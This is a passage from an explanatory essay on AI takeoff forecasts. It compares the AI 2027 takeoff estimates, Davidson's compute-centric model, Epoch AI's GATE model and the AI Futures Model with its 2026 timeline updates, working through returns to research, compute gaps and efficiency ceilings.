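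The stock of research grows from 10 years to 15, which is 0.58 doublings, while the multiplier doubles 2.3 times. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If humans needed 10 years instead of 5, the stock would double once and r would be 2.3.

The r of 4 is a by-product of the forecast. It restates the guess about the SC-to-SAR interval in different units, so it cannot support that guess. If the multiplier rose tenfold instead of fivefold over the same 5 years, r would be 5.7. But the estimate of 19 human-only years for the next step, from an SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), would not change, because its formula uses only the 10 and the 5.

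Comparing the guess with outside estimates could still reveal a problem if it were far from all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the comparison this way, describing 4 as on the high end of Davidson's calculations but "not wildly off". That is fair if the comparison is with Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. However, the human-only counterfactual holds hardware fixed, so the better comparison is with their range of 0.5 to 2, and an r of 4 is twice the top of that range.

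Working in the other direction shows how much depends on this. The table keeps the 10-year stock and the fivefold rise in the multiplier, and calculates the intervals from r. The last column applies the forecast's multipliers, which rise from 25 to 250 during the step from SAR to SIAR:

| r | Human-only years from median researcher to SAR | Human-only years from SAR to SIAR | Calendar years from SAR to SIAR |
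|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 28 | 520 | 8 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | 0.3 |

At r = 1.2, a step that takes about four months in the published forecast would take eight years, even though r is still above 1. The 28 years needed to reach an SAR would also fall just outside Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

Davidson's value describes efficiency, but the table needs an r for the multiplier, so the value doesn't establish that the step would take eight years. Converting it would require knowing how much faster research goes each time algorithms become twice as efficient on the same chips, and nobody has measured that at an AI company.

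## How do economic models turn rates of progress into takeoff times?

The simplest way to get a takeoff time from growth rates is to divide a distance by a speed. Suppose the AI at a later milestone takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the AI at an earlier one. If algorithms improve 3x a year and training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year, and

years = ln(10,000) / ln(15) = 3.4

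A company with fixed training compute would need 8.4 years at 3x a year from algorithms alone, or 12.4 years at 2.1x, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. The size of the gap matters as much as the speed:

| Gap in effective compute | 15x a year | 3x a year | 2.1x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 10,000x | 3.4 years | 8.4 years | 12.4 years |
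| 100 million x | 6.8 years | 17 years | 25 years |

This calculation treats growth as constant, but AI would speed up research during the period, and improvements would become harder to find. Companies also can't keep raising their budgets at the same rate forever. A company that can train a very capable AI may not have enough chips to run many copies of it. Economic models try to account for these effects by making growth depend on spending, staff and the work AI does.

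### The gap between partial and full automation

Tom Davidson built such a model for *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, introduces a website where readers can try their own inputs.

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and organizations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough chips to replace the people doing the work. He chose 20% because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, while at 50% AI would already be transforming the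 economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

This period is earlier than the takeoff in *AI 2027*. It ends before superintelligence, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

His best guess is that training an AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 FLOP, and that 10^32 would be enough for AI that can perform 20% of tasks. The gap is therefore 10,000x, though he considers anything from about 10x to 100 million x plausible. He bases it on several weak pieces of evidence:

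| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size | about 100,000x |
| People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average, which Davidson extrapolates to a brain ten times as large | 10x to 100x |
| Reorganizing work around an AI that can do only part of a job is difficult | smaller than the other evidence suggests |
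| Some tasks might require training on month-long projects instead of ten-second ones | more than 100,000x |

None of these measures the gap directly. The comparison with brains is especially doubtful because, as Davidson points out, AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Such an AI could automate a fifth of all work long before it matched people at everything, which would widen the gap.

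### Growth without help from AI

Davidson first works out how long the gap would take to cross if nobody used AI to speed up research or production. This resembles a human-only interval, except that staff, budgets and chips all keep growing. He expects investment to accelerate once people recognize what AI is worth, which in the model happens when it could automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, he assumes:

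| What grows | Assumption | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 1.4x |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 1.3x |
| World spending on computing power | Doubles every 3 years | 1.3x |
| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run | Rises quickly until it reaches a cap | about 3x |

The last row provides most of the growth at first, but none once a single training run uses all the chips. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at the start and 0.4 later. At the average of 0.5, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to close.

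Davidson's full model ties the rates of progress in algorithms and chips to research spending instead of fixing them. It uses the same kind of equation that economists use to study whether ideas are getting harder to find. Each doubling of cumulative spending produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency and about 5 doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson calls his estimate of past spending on software research shaky.

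When he simulates these relationships in more detail, still without help from AI, the gap takes about 12 years to cross instead of eight.

### How partial automation speeds up research

In Davidson's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as the effective compute of the largest training run rises. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). Companies can also run many more AIs than the people who used to do those tasks. If the number of AIs were unlimited, the total gain would be 1/(1 − x)³.

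| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

Amdahl's law would cap the gain at the smallest value in this table. Davidson's model allows larger gains because extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on the others. The degree of substitution is his guess. The exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, so the tasks are complements and the remaining human work still limits progress. With a lower elasticity, the exponent would be closer to 1.

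Even with full automation, research in the model is limited by other inputs. Software research requires computing power for experiments, which no amount of AI labor can fully replace, and hardware research requires equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

At each step, the simulation then calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses it to determine which tasks AI can perform. Automating those tasks raises research output and world output, which lead to better algorithms, better chips and bigger budgets, and so to a larger training run in the next step. With Davidson's best guesses, this feedback shortens takeoff from 12 years to five.

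The acceleration comes mostly at the end. This table gives the median doubling times, in years, across his simulations:

| Time before full automation | Algorithmic efficiency | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The hardware progress in the last row is hard to believe. Computing power per dollar would double about every four months, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips took about 15 months from launch to make up most purchases. Davidson himself thinks world output grows too fast in the model, because the model assumes that companies deploy AI without delay.

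### Davidson's takeoff times

To account for uncertainty about the inputs, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen values.

| Estimate | Median, or single estimate | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Simple calculation without AI help | 8 years | |
| Full model without AI help | 12 years | |
| Full model with AI help | 5 years | |
| Random simulations | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
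| Davidson's overall judgment | 3 years | 0.3 to 20 years |

The random simulations have a shorter median partly because he discarded combinations of inputs that would mean AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. A wide gap often implies this, so discarding those combinations reduced the median gap from 10,000x to about 2,000x. His overall judgment has a wider range because sudden leaps in ability could make takeoff faster than in the model, and delays in gathering data and putting AI to use could make it slower.

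These times are for the whole economy. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the simulations give a median of 4.3 years. This period can start much earlier because AI research may be easier to automate than most work.

A narrower gap shortens takeoff but can postpone AGI. If AGI still requires 10^36 FLOP and the gap shrinks from 10,000x to 100x, AI that can do 20% of tasks requires 10^34 FLOP instead of 10^32. Researchers then have to make more progress before AI gives them much help.

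### Progress faster than the model assumed

The simulations put the median date for automating all cognitive tasks at 2043. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. For past progress, he used a doubling time of 2.5 years for algorithmic efficiency, which he called conservative because most measurements in specific fields gave one to two years. Ho and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of about eight months for language models.

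The largest training run that Davidson mentions used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude short of his requirement for AGI. By a rough calculation, closing that gap takes 23 years at his average pace of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year without help from AI. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 2.83x a year, effective compute grows by 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the gap takes ten years. With updated inputs, the full model's median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

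The higher rate affects how long takeoff lasts as well as when it happens. At 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, closing the 10,000x gap takes 3.5 years even without help from AI, less than half of the eight years in Davidson's simple calculation.

Faster past progress also suggests higher returns to research. Davidson's figures imply that cumulative spending on software research had been growing about 25% a year. If the same spending doubled efficiency every eight months, each doubling of cumulative spending would have produced about 4.7 doublings of efficiency instead of 1.25. However, research effort may also have grown faster than he estimated, which would lower the returns again. In that case, correcting only the rate of progress would make takeoff look too fast.

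The compute requirement for AGI is also uncertain. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. In that case, a company could still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used for its largest training run, which would cover much of the gap.

### After full automation

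Davidson focuses mostly on the period leading up to AGI, but he expects superintelligence to arrive within a year of AGI. He argues that algorithmic efficiency already doubles about once a year and that AGIs would multiply the labor used for software research more than tenfold, so the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less.

That argument uses a faster rate than the one in the model. If efficiency doubled every 2.5 years without AI, research running ten times as fast would need three months for the first doubling. Ten times as much labor doesn't necessarily make research ten times as fast. Davidson acknowledges that harder problems, expensive experiments and training runs lasting several months could slow progress, but thinks a year would probably be long enough.

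### Making research depend on investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) puts Davidson's idea of an effective-compute gap into a model of the whole economy. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment, while Davidson largely assumes how fast investment grows.

An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, ordinary capital, and research on software and hardware to maximize the value of present and future consumption. Investment raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. With a gap of 10,000x, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.

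*GATE* uses the law of motion from Davidson's model for both software and hardware research, with research spending as the input. This avoids having to track how much research people and AI each do, but it leaves out the most direct feedback in takeoff. AI that made research labor almost free would let every dollar buy more research. In *GATE*, AI speeds up research by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more to spend, but it doesn't make each dollar of research spending more productive. A user can raise the exponent on research effort (λ) to allow for automation, but it doesn't rise by itself as AI improves. The model is therefore better suited to showing how AI affects economic growth than to predicting a software intelligence explosion.

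The model represents hardware in more detail than the simple calculation at the start of this section. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips. Suppose a company's chips lose 30% of their value a year, as in one estimate that Epoch AI cites, and the company spends just enough to replace the losses. If algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles immediately, but if new chips suddenly provide twice as much computing power per dollar, its effective compute is only 26% higher after a year. The cost of expanding also rises steeply when the world tries to buy many more chips at once, because factories take years to build.

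The planner is less realistic because it invests in research for everyone's benefit, while a company considers mainly its own profits and would probably spend less. One optional setting reduces the returns the planner expects. Another makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate every task, which encourages more cautious investment. With the median parameter values, the model predicts AGI in 2034.

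Growth in models of this kind tends to level off once AI can do all the work, because the models leave out AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy. Epoch AI lists better predictions for the period after full automation as future work.

### Ceilings on software efficiency

Algorithms can't keep improving forever on the same chips. Epoch AI notes that many standard algorithms already match the theoretical minimum for how quickly their running time grows with the size of a problem. *GATE* therefore includes a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency and multiplies the growth rate by

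(log ceiling − log current efficiency) / (log ceiling − log starting efficiency)

This fraction starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. When algorithms have covered half the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, they improve at half the rate they otherwise would.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is, and users can choose their own. To see how much the choice matters, take one ceiling of 10,000 times the starting efficiency and another of a trillion (10^12) times. The table assumes that algorithms would improve 3x a year without a ceiling:

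| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Ceiling of 10,000x | Ceiling of 10^12 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 100x | 5.8 years | 4.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000x | 11.6 years | 7.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000x | never | 10.2 years | 8.4 years |

The ceiling matters much less when computing power is growing too. If training compute rises 5x a year, the 10,000x gap in effective compute takes 3.7 years to cross with the lower ceiling, 3.5 with the higher one and 3.4 with none, because the gap closes before the lower ceiling has much effect. With fixed hardware, the lower ceiling makes the same gap impossible to cross. Two forecasters who use the same measured rates but assume different ceilings could therefore agree about the next few years and disagree completely about a software intelligence explosion.

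A single ceiling also doesn't distinguish algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for an existing ability from progress that makes a new ability possible. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of the model and says researchers don't understand how the two are related well enough to model them separately.

### Years of progress compressed into one

Davidson and Houlden start with AI that can do all AI research on a fixed supply of chips, the case where Davidson's earlier model is weakest. They measure an intelligence explosion by how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into one year. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

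This measure is easier to interpret than a growth factor, but its meaning depends on how fast effective compute normally grows. If the normal rate is 15x a year, three years of progress is a factor of about 3,400 and ten years is a factor of nearly 600 billion. Computing power normally supplies more than half of this growth on a logarithmic scale, so to reach the ten-year figure, algorithms have to improve far more than they would in ten ordinary years.

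The answer depends on how much AI speeds up research at first, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how far algorithms are from their limits. A simplified calculation shows how the first two interact. It assumes that algorithms previously improved 3x a year, that the returns to research effort, r, stay constant, and that there is no ceiling. The table gives the initial speed-up needed to fit the progress into one year:

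| r, measured by algorithmic efficiency | Three years of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67x | 230,000x |
| 1 | 7.4x | 25x |
| 1.2 | 4.1x | 5.4x |
| 2 | 1.8x | 1.8x |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates so sharply that ten years of progress take little longer than three. At Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, raising the initial speed-up from 4.1x to 5.4x is enough to get all ten years of progress. Much of the difference between their two probabilities must therefore come from cases where r is lower or where algorithms approach their limits before ten years of progress.

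The limits on total progress can be decisive. If progress normally runs at 15x a year, a ceiling of 10,000x allows at most 3.4 years' worth of progress at that rate, however capable the AI researchers are, and a ceiling of 10^12x allows about ten years' worth.

One author estimated the distance to the limits by interviewing people about how far efficiency could exceed the human brain's, then having others review the results. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he calls these estimates especially speculative. He also agrees that the real uncertainty is much greater than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% could therefore be too low even if the other inputs are right.

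### What the models measure and what they assume

| Model | Inputs based on measurements | Inputs based on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed | Growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency | Size of the gap; constant growth |
| Davidson | Past progress in algorithms and chips; past research spending | Requirement for AGI; size of the gap; future investment; how well AI can replace human work and experiments |
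| *GATE* | Price and performance of current chips; current spending on computing power | Requirement for full automation; size of the gap; the planner's choices; ceilings |
| Davidson and Houlden | Past returns to software research | Adjustments to those returns; initial speed-up from AI; distance to the limits |

Each model uses measurements of how fast AI has progressed, but its estimate of how much more progress is needed rests almost entirely on judgment. Better measurements of algorithmic progress would therefore reduce only part of the uncertainty about takeoff times. Neither of the larger models includes data as a separate input. Davidson suggests that a fuller model could let developers cross the gap between milestones with better data and training environments as well as more computing power.

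Forecasters also need to correct newer measurements before entering them in Davidson's model, because the model adds the speedup from AI separately. If algorithms improve 6x a year at a company where AI already makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, the rate to enter is 6^(1/1.5), or 3.3x a year.

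## Why did the authors of AI 2027 rebuild their forecast?

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long unaided humans would need for each step, then divided that time by a guessed progress multiplier. The AI Futures Model, which their group published in December 2025, instead calculates the length of each step by simulating how quickly a company improves its software, given the people, AI and chips it has at each moment.

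With median settings, a superhuman coder (SC) arrives three to five years later in the new forecast than in the old one, and a takeoff of about a year is less likely. The AI Futures Project attributes more of this change to better modeling than to new evidence about AI.

### How the new model works

The model first estimates when AI could replace a company's coders. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a set success rate. An AI that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of one hour.

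METR plots the horizon against calendar time. The AI Futures Project plots it against effective compute, because a trend in calendar time would change if companies bought fewer chips or AI sped up research. The project extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder (AC) to find the effective compute an AC requires. This step still uses the human-only counterfactual, because the model converts dates into effective compute by simulating progress without help from AI.

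The rest of the model is a loop, shown here without its constants:

- experiments completed = a combination of coding labor and experiment compute
- research effort = research taste × experiments completed
- growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β
- effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding and its research taste improves, which raises research effort again. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the economists' law of motion. Computing power also keeps growing, whereas *Takeoff Forecast* held it fixed.

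Coding labor and experiment compute are complements in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Automating more coding therefore helps less and less once compute limits experiments. Coders also work imperfectly in parallel, so 100 times as many coders provide only about 10 times as much effective labor.

The model sets the research taste of the median researcher at the company to 1. A top researcher, better than 99.9% of colleagues, has a value of 3.7 and so learns 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. As AI's research taste improves, it replaces each researcher it outperforms. When it matches the top researcher, it is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This SAR is easier to build than the one in *AI 2027*, which also had to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

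### Five more years to a superhuman coder

With median settings, the older model based on time horizons gave January 2027 for an SC, and the new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference of about five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the SC | about 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
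| Experiment compute included as an input | about 1 year |

The first row includes a mistake. The old model assumed, without the authors noticing, that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, with the median β of 0.315, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software about 9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. The growth rate then returns to its earlier level, because each further gain is harder to find.

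The old model also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems well short of an SC. If a company was halfway to an SC in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the model put its speed-up halfway to an SC's on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.2x if an SC gives 5x. About half of the difference from the new model came from a bug in this interpolation, and the rest from choosing an optimistic method.

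The third and fourth rows concern a problem with any rate measured while companies were expanding. The old model treated labor as the only input to software progress, so it could not account for slower chip purchases reducing the number of experiments. The new model includes experiment compute and projects slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff.

Only part of the five years therefore reflects what the forecasters learned about AI. The clearest example is the 0.6 years that came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than they expected.

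Lifland had already suspected that the old model was too fast. Its longer version gave December 2028 for the SC, while his own median was 2030. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Does each doubling come faster than the last?

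The AI Futures Project now calls the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift". To compare the old and new takeoff models, it divides the time each doubling of uplift takes by the time the previous doubling took, once AI does all the research. It calls this ratio b, and progress accelerates if b is below 1.

In the old model, b is 2^(1/r − 1), with the returns to research effort (r) measured by uplift. The AI Futures Project calculates that r was 2.77 at one point in that model and 1.56 at another, so b was between 0.64 and 0.78, or about 0.7. (*Takeoff Forecast* itself gives an r of about 4, which would make b about 0.59.)

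The new model has no single equivalent, because coding, taste and computing power all change at once. The AI Futures Project therefore considers a case in which only taste improves. If taste rises by m doublings for each doubling of effective compute, then

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

When m is larger than β, taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The AI Futures Project calls the resulting acceleration a taste-only singularity. The project's median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m give a b of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

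If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when b is 0.7 and 45 months when b is 1.2. The AI Futures Project is far from certain about the value of b, which is below 1 in 38% of its simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

Most of the difference from the old model comes from m. The value of β actually favors fast progress, because it corresponds to 3.2 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort, which is more than most values measured for other kinds of software.

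A rough calculation converts these values back into human-only intervals. At the median m, getting from the median researcher's taste to the top researcher's takes about 200 times as much effective compute. Getting from there to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) takes a further 38,000 times. If staff and chips are fixed and algorithms initially improve 3x a year, the intervals are:

| Step | *Takeoff Forecast* | New model's median values |
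|---|---|---|
| Median researcher to SAR | 5 years | about 12 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | about 400 years |

Growing resources make an enormous difference here. If effective compute kept rising 15x a year, the same steps would take about two and four years, even with no further speed-up from AI. This is why the new model can still produce a fairly quick takeoff when b is above 1. In fact, it gives a 38% chance that the path from SC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at least as fast as the old model's median. (That this matches the share of simulations with b below 1 is a coincidence.)

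### How quickly research taste improves

The takeoff forecast thus depends heavily on how much AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project estimated this from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. If AI went from matching the median person to matching the best on those measures while effective compute rose by some factor, it might cross the human range of research taste at a similar rate.

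This is weak evidence, because AI can cross the human range quickly in a game it can practice millions of times, but a researcher has to learn from a few expensive experiments. There is little comparable data on research taste.

The estimate also depends on how fast effective compute grew in the past. If training compute grew 5x a year and algorithms improved 10x a year instead of 3x, the same gain in ability would be spread over more effective compute, so the improvement per tenfold increase would be about 30% smaller. Faster past progress would also lower β, which would change b in the opposite direction.

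One outside guess is fairly close. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from an AI safety organization, suggests that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars". The AI Futures Project's median values work out to about 1.35. The next table keeps β at 0.315 and shows how b changes with this rate:

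| Standard deviations of taste per tenfold increase | b |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (Redwood Research) | 1.35 |
| 1.35 (AI Futures Model, median) | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0.7 |

The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Redwood Research measures people across a whole profession, who probably vary more than the researchers at one company. Still, raising the rate from 1.35 to 1.7 would be enough for acceleration, and an estimate based on other abilities could be off by that much. Reproducing the old model's b would take a much larger change.

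The model also extrapolates research taste far beyond the human range. It assumes that each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, which gives an SIAR about 51 times the median researcher's taste. Twelve survey responses suggest that this assumption roughly holds between the median researcher and the best, but they provide no evidence about AI that is three times as far from the median as the best researcher.

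One reader of the announcement questioned whether taste is a general ability. He argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments, and that it goes out of date as the field changes. If so, a company short of chips would also be short of the experience that improves taste, and a taste-only singularity would be harder to start.

### Takeoff times from the model and from judgment

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo simply accepts the model's results. These are Lifland's forecasts from December 2025 for the time from an AC to an ASI:

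| | Model with his settings | His overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | 2 years |

He expects a faster takeoff than the model does for two main reasons. The model leaves out how AI could help design and produce chips and how it could affect the wider economy, which might matter within a year. It also assumes research will keep needing the same mix of labor and experiments, but a company with vast amounts of AI labor could choose projects that need fewer chips.

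The first reason mostly affects cases without a taste-only singularity, where Lifland thinks extra hardware could still get a company to ASI within three years. He therefore raises the three-year probability much more than the one-year probability.

Kokotajlo similarly adjusted the results from his own settings, moving some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His median was 1.5 years. He trusts the model less for takeoff than for the date of the AC, and thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better estimates of the parameters.

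Kokotajlo also questions the new model's tendency to produce faster takeoffs when the SC arrives early. This happens partly because the same settings make AI more helpful both before and after the SC. Among simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a b below the old model's, compared with 17% overall. But Kokotajlo thinks takeoff could be extremely fast if the SC arrives late, because companies will have accumulated far more chips.

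Lifland moved his forecast for the AC later, from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of data, which the model doesn't treat as a separate input. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of 2029.

### Problems with the time horizon

No one knows what time horizon an AC would need. In December 2025, Kokotajlo estimated three years of human work at an 80% success rate, and Lifland estimated more than a century. Such long tasks are also hard to define. A person on a three-year project gets feedback from managers and colleagues, and it isn't clear how much feedback an AI with a three-year horizon should get.

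The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the authors expect each doubling of the horizon to take less effective compute than the last. Assuming steady exponential growth instead moved Kokotajlo's date for the AC from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about 4 months seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

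Another reader objected that the argument about infinite horizons only describes how a measurement behaves as AI improves, and gives no reason to expect AI to improve faster or to speed up research at a lower level of ability. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. His reply is reasonable for horizons measured on actual tasks that take years, but METR has no such tasks, so the model relies on extrapolation.

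The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, the horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. For randomly selected work inside AI companies, it appears to be a third to a half of METR's figure. A forecaster who extrapolates from the tasks that are easiest to check would expect full coding automation much too soon.

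### The 2026 updates

By April 2026, the evidence had led the authors to expect faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

METR had released a new version of its measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the horizon required for an AC from 3 years to 1. If the horizon doubled steadily every 4 months, that change alone would bring the AC about six months closer.

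In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways to estimate the effective compute required for an AC. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. In its simplest form, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to an AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

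Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x uplift now, a 20x uplift for an AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. This gives 5 × log2(19) = 21 months, or May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2x, near the top of the estimates from METR's second developer trial, the same formula would give 33 months.

This method's endpoint is easier to define than the time horizon's, but its measurements are poor. In Anthropic's surveys, employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened that to 3.5 months because one model was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. Exaggeration by employees would not affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration grew over time.

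The three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. They are not fully independent checks, because the same people chose the settings for all three and used the same simulation of research. The three forecasters also still disagreed with one another:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median date of the AC | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
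| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August version also corrected the takeoff part of the model. A company has to train a new AI before it benefits from most algorithmic improvements, and the model now simulates that training. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Grading AI 2027

In the same update, Lifland and colleagues judged that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continued at those speeds, that milestone would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028.

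That extrapolation assumes that the grade measures progress toward an SC, but the grade covers many kinds of prediction. In an earlier grading, the authors put the overall pace at about 65% of what they had predicted, but AI's speed-up of research at only 17%. Benchmark scores and data center construction had kept the average up, but the speed-up matters more for a takeoff forecast.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

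All of them now expect an SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They base the new forecast on several calculations:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
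| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The first result deserves the least trust because it keeps only simulations that were very unlikely under the model. If the speed-up has a cause that the model leaves out, those simulations match it for the wrong reason, and their later events are a poor guide to what will happen. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They have not settled on why the model was wrong.

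The other methods avoid this problem but have other weaknesses. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and Anthropic rated its own research. The research taste calculation depends on METR's assessment of one company. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the low end of METR's range, 1.3x, corresponds to an AI speed-up of only about 1.2x. In that case there would be much less reason to abandon the August forecast. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

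The December 2025 rebuild was correct to include diminishing returns, but if METR is right, part of the rebuild went too far. With Lifland's settings, the rebuilt model estimated that AI made algorithmic research only 1.1 times as fast in late 2025, and it projected too little growth over the following year.

### When companies slow down on purpose

The August forecasts assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Companies have already departed from these assumptions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused training again in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which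 it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

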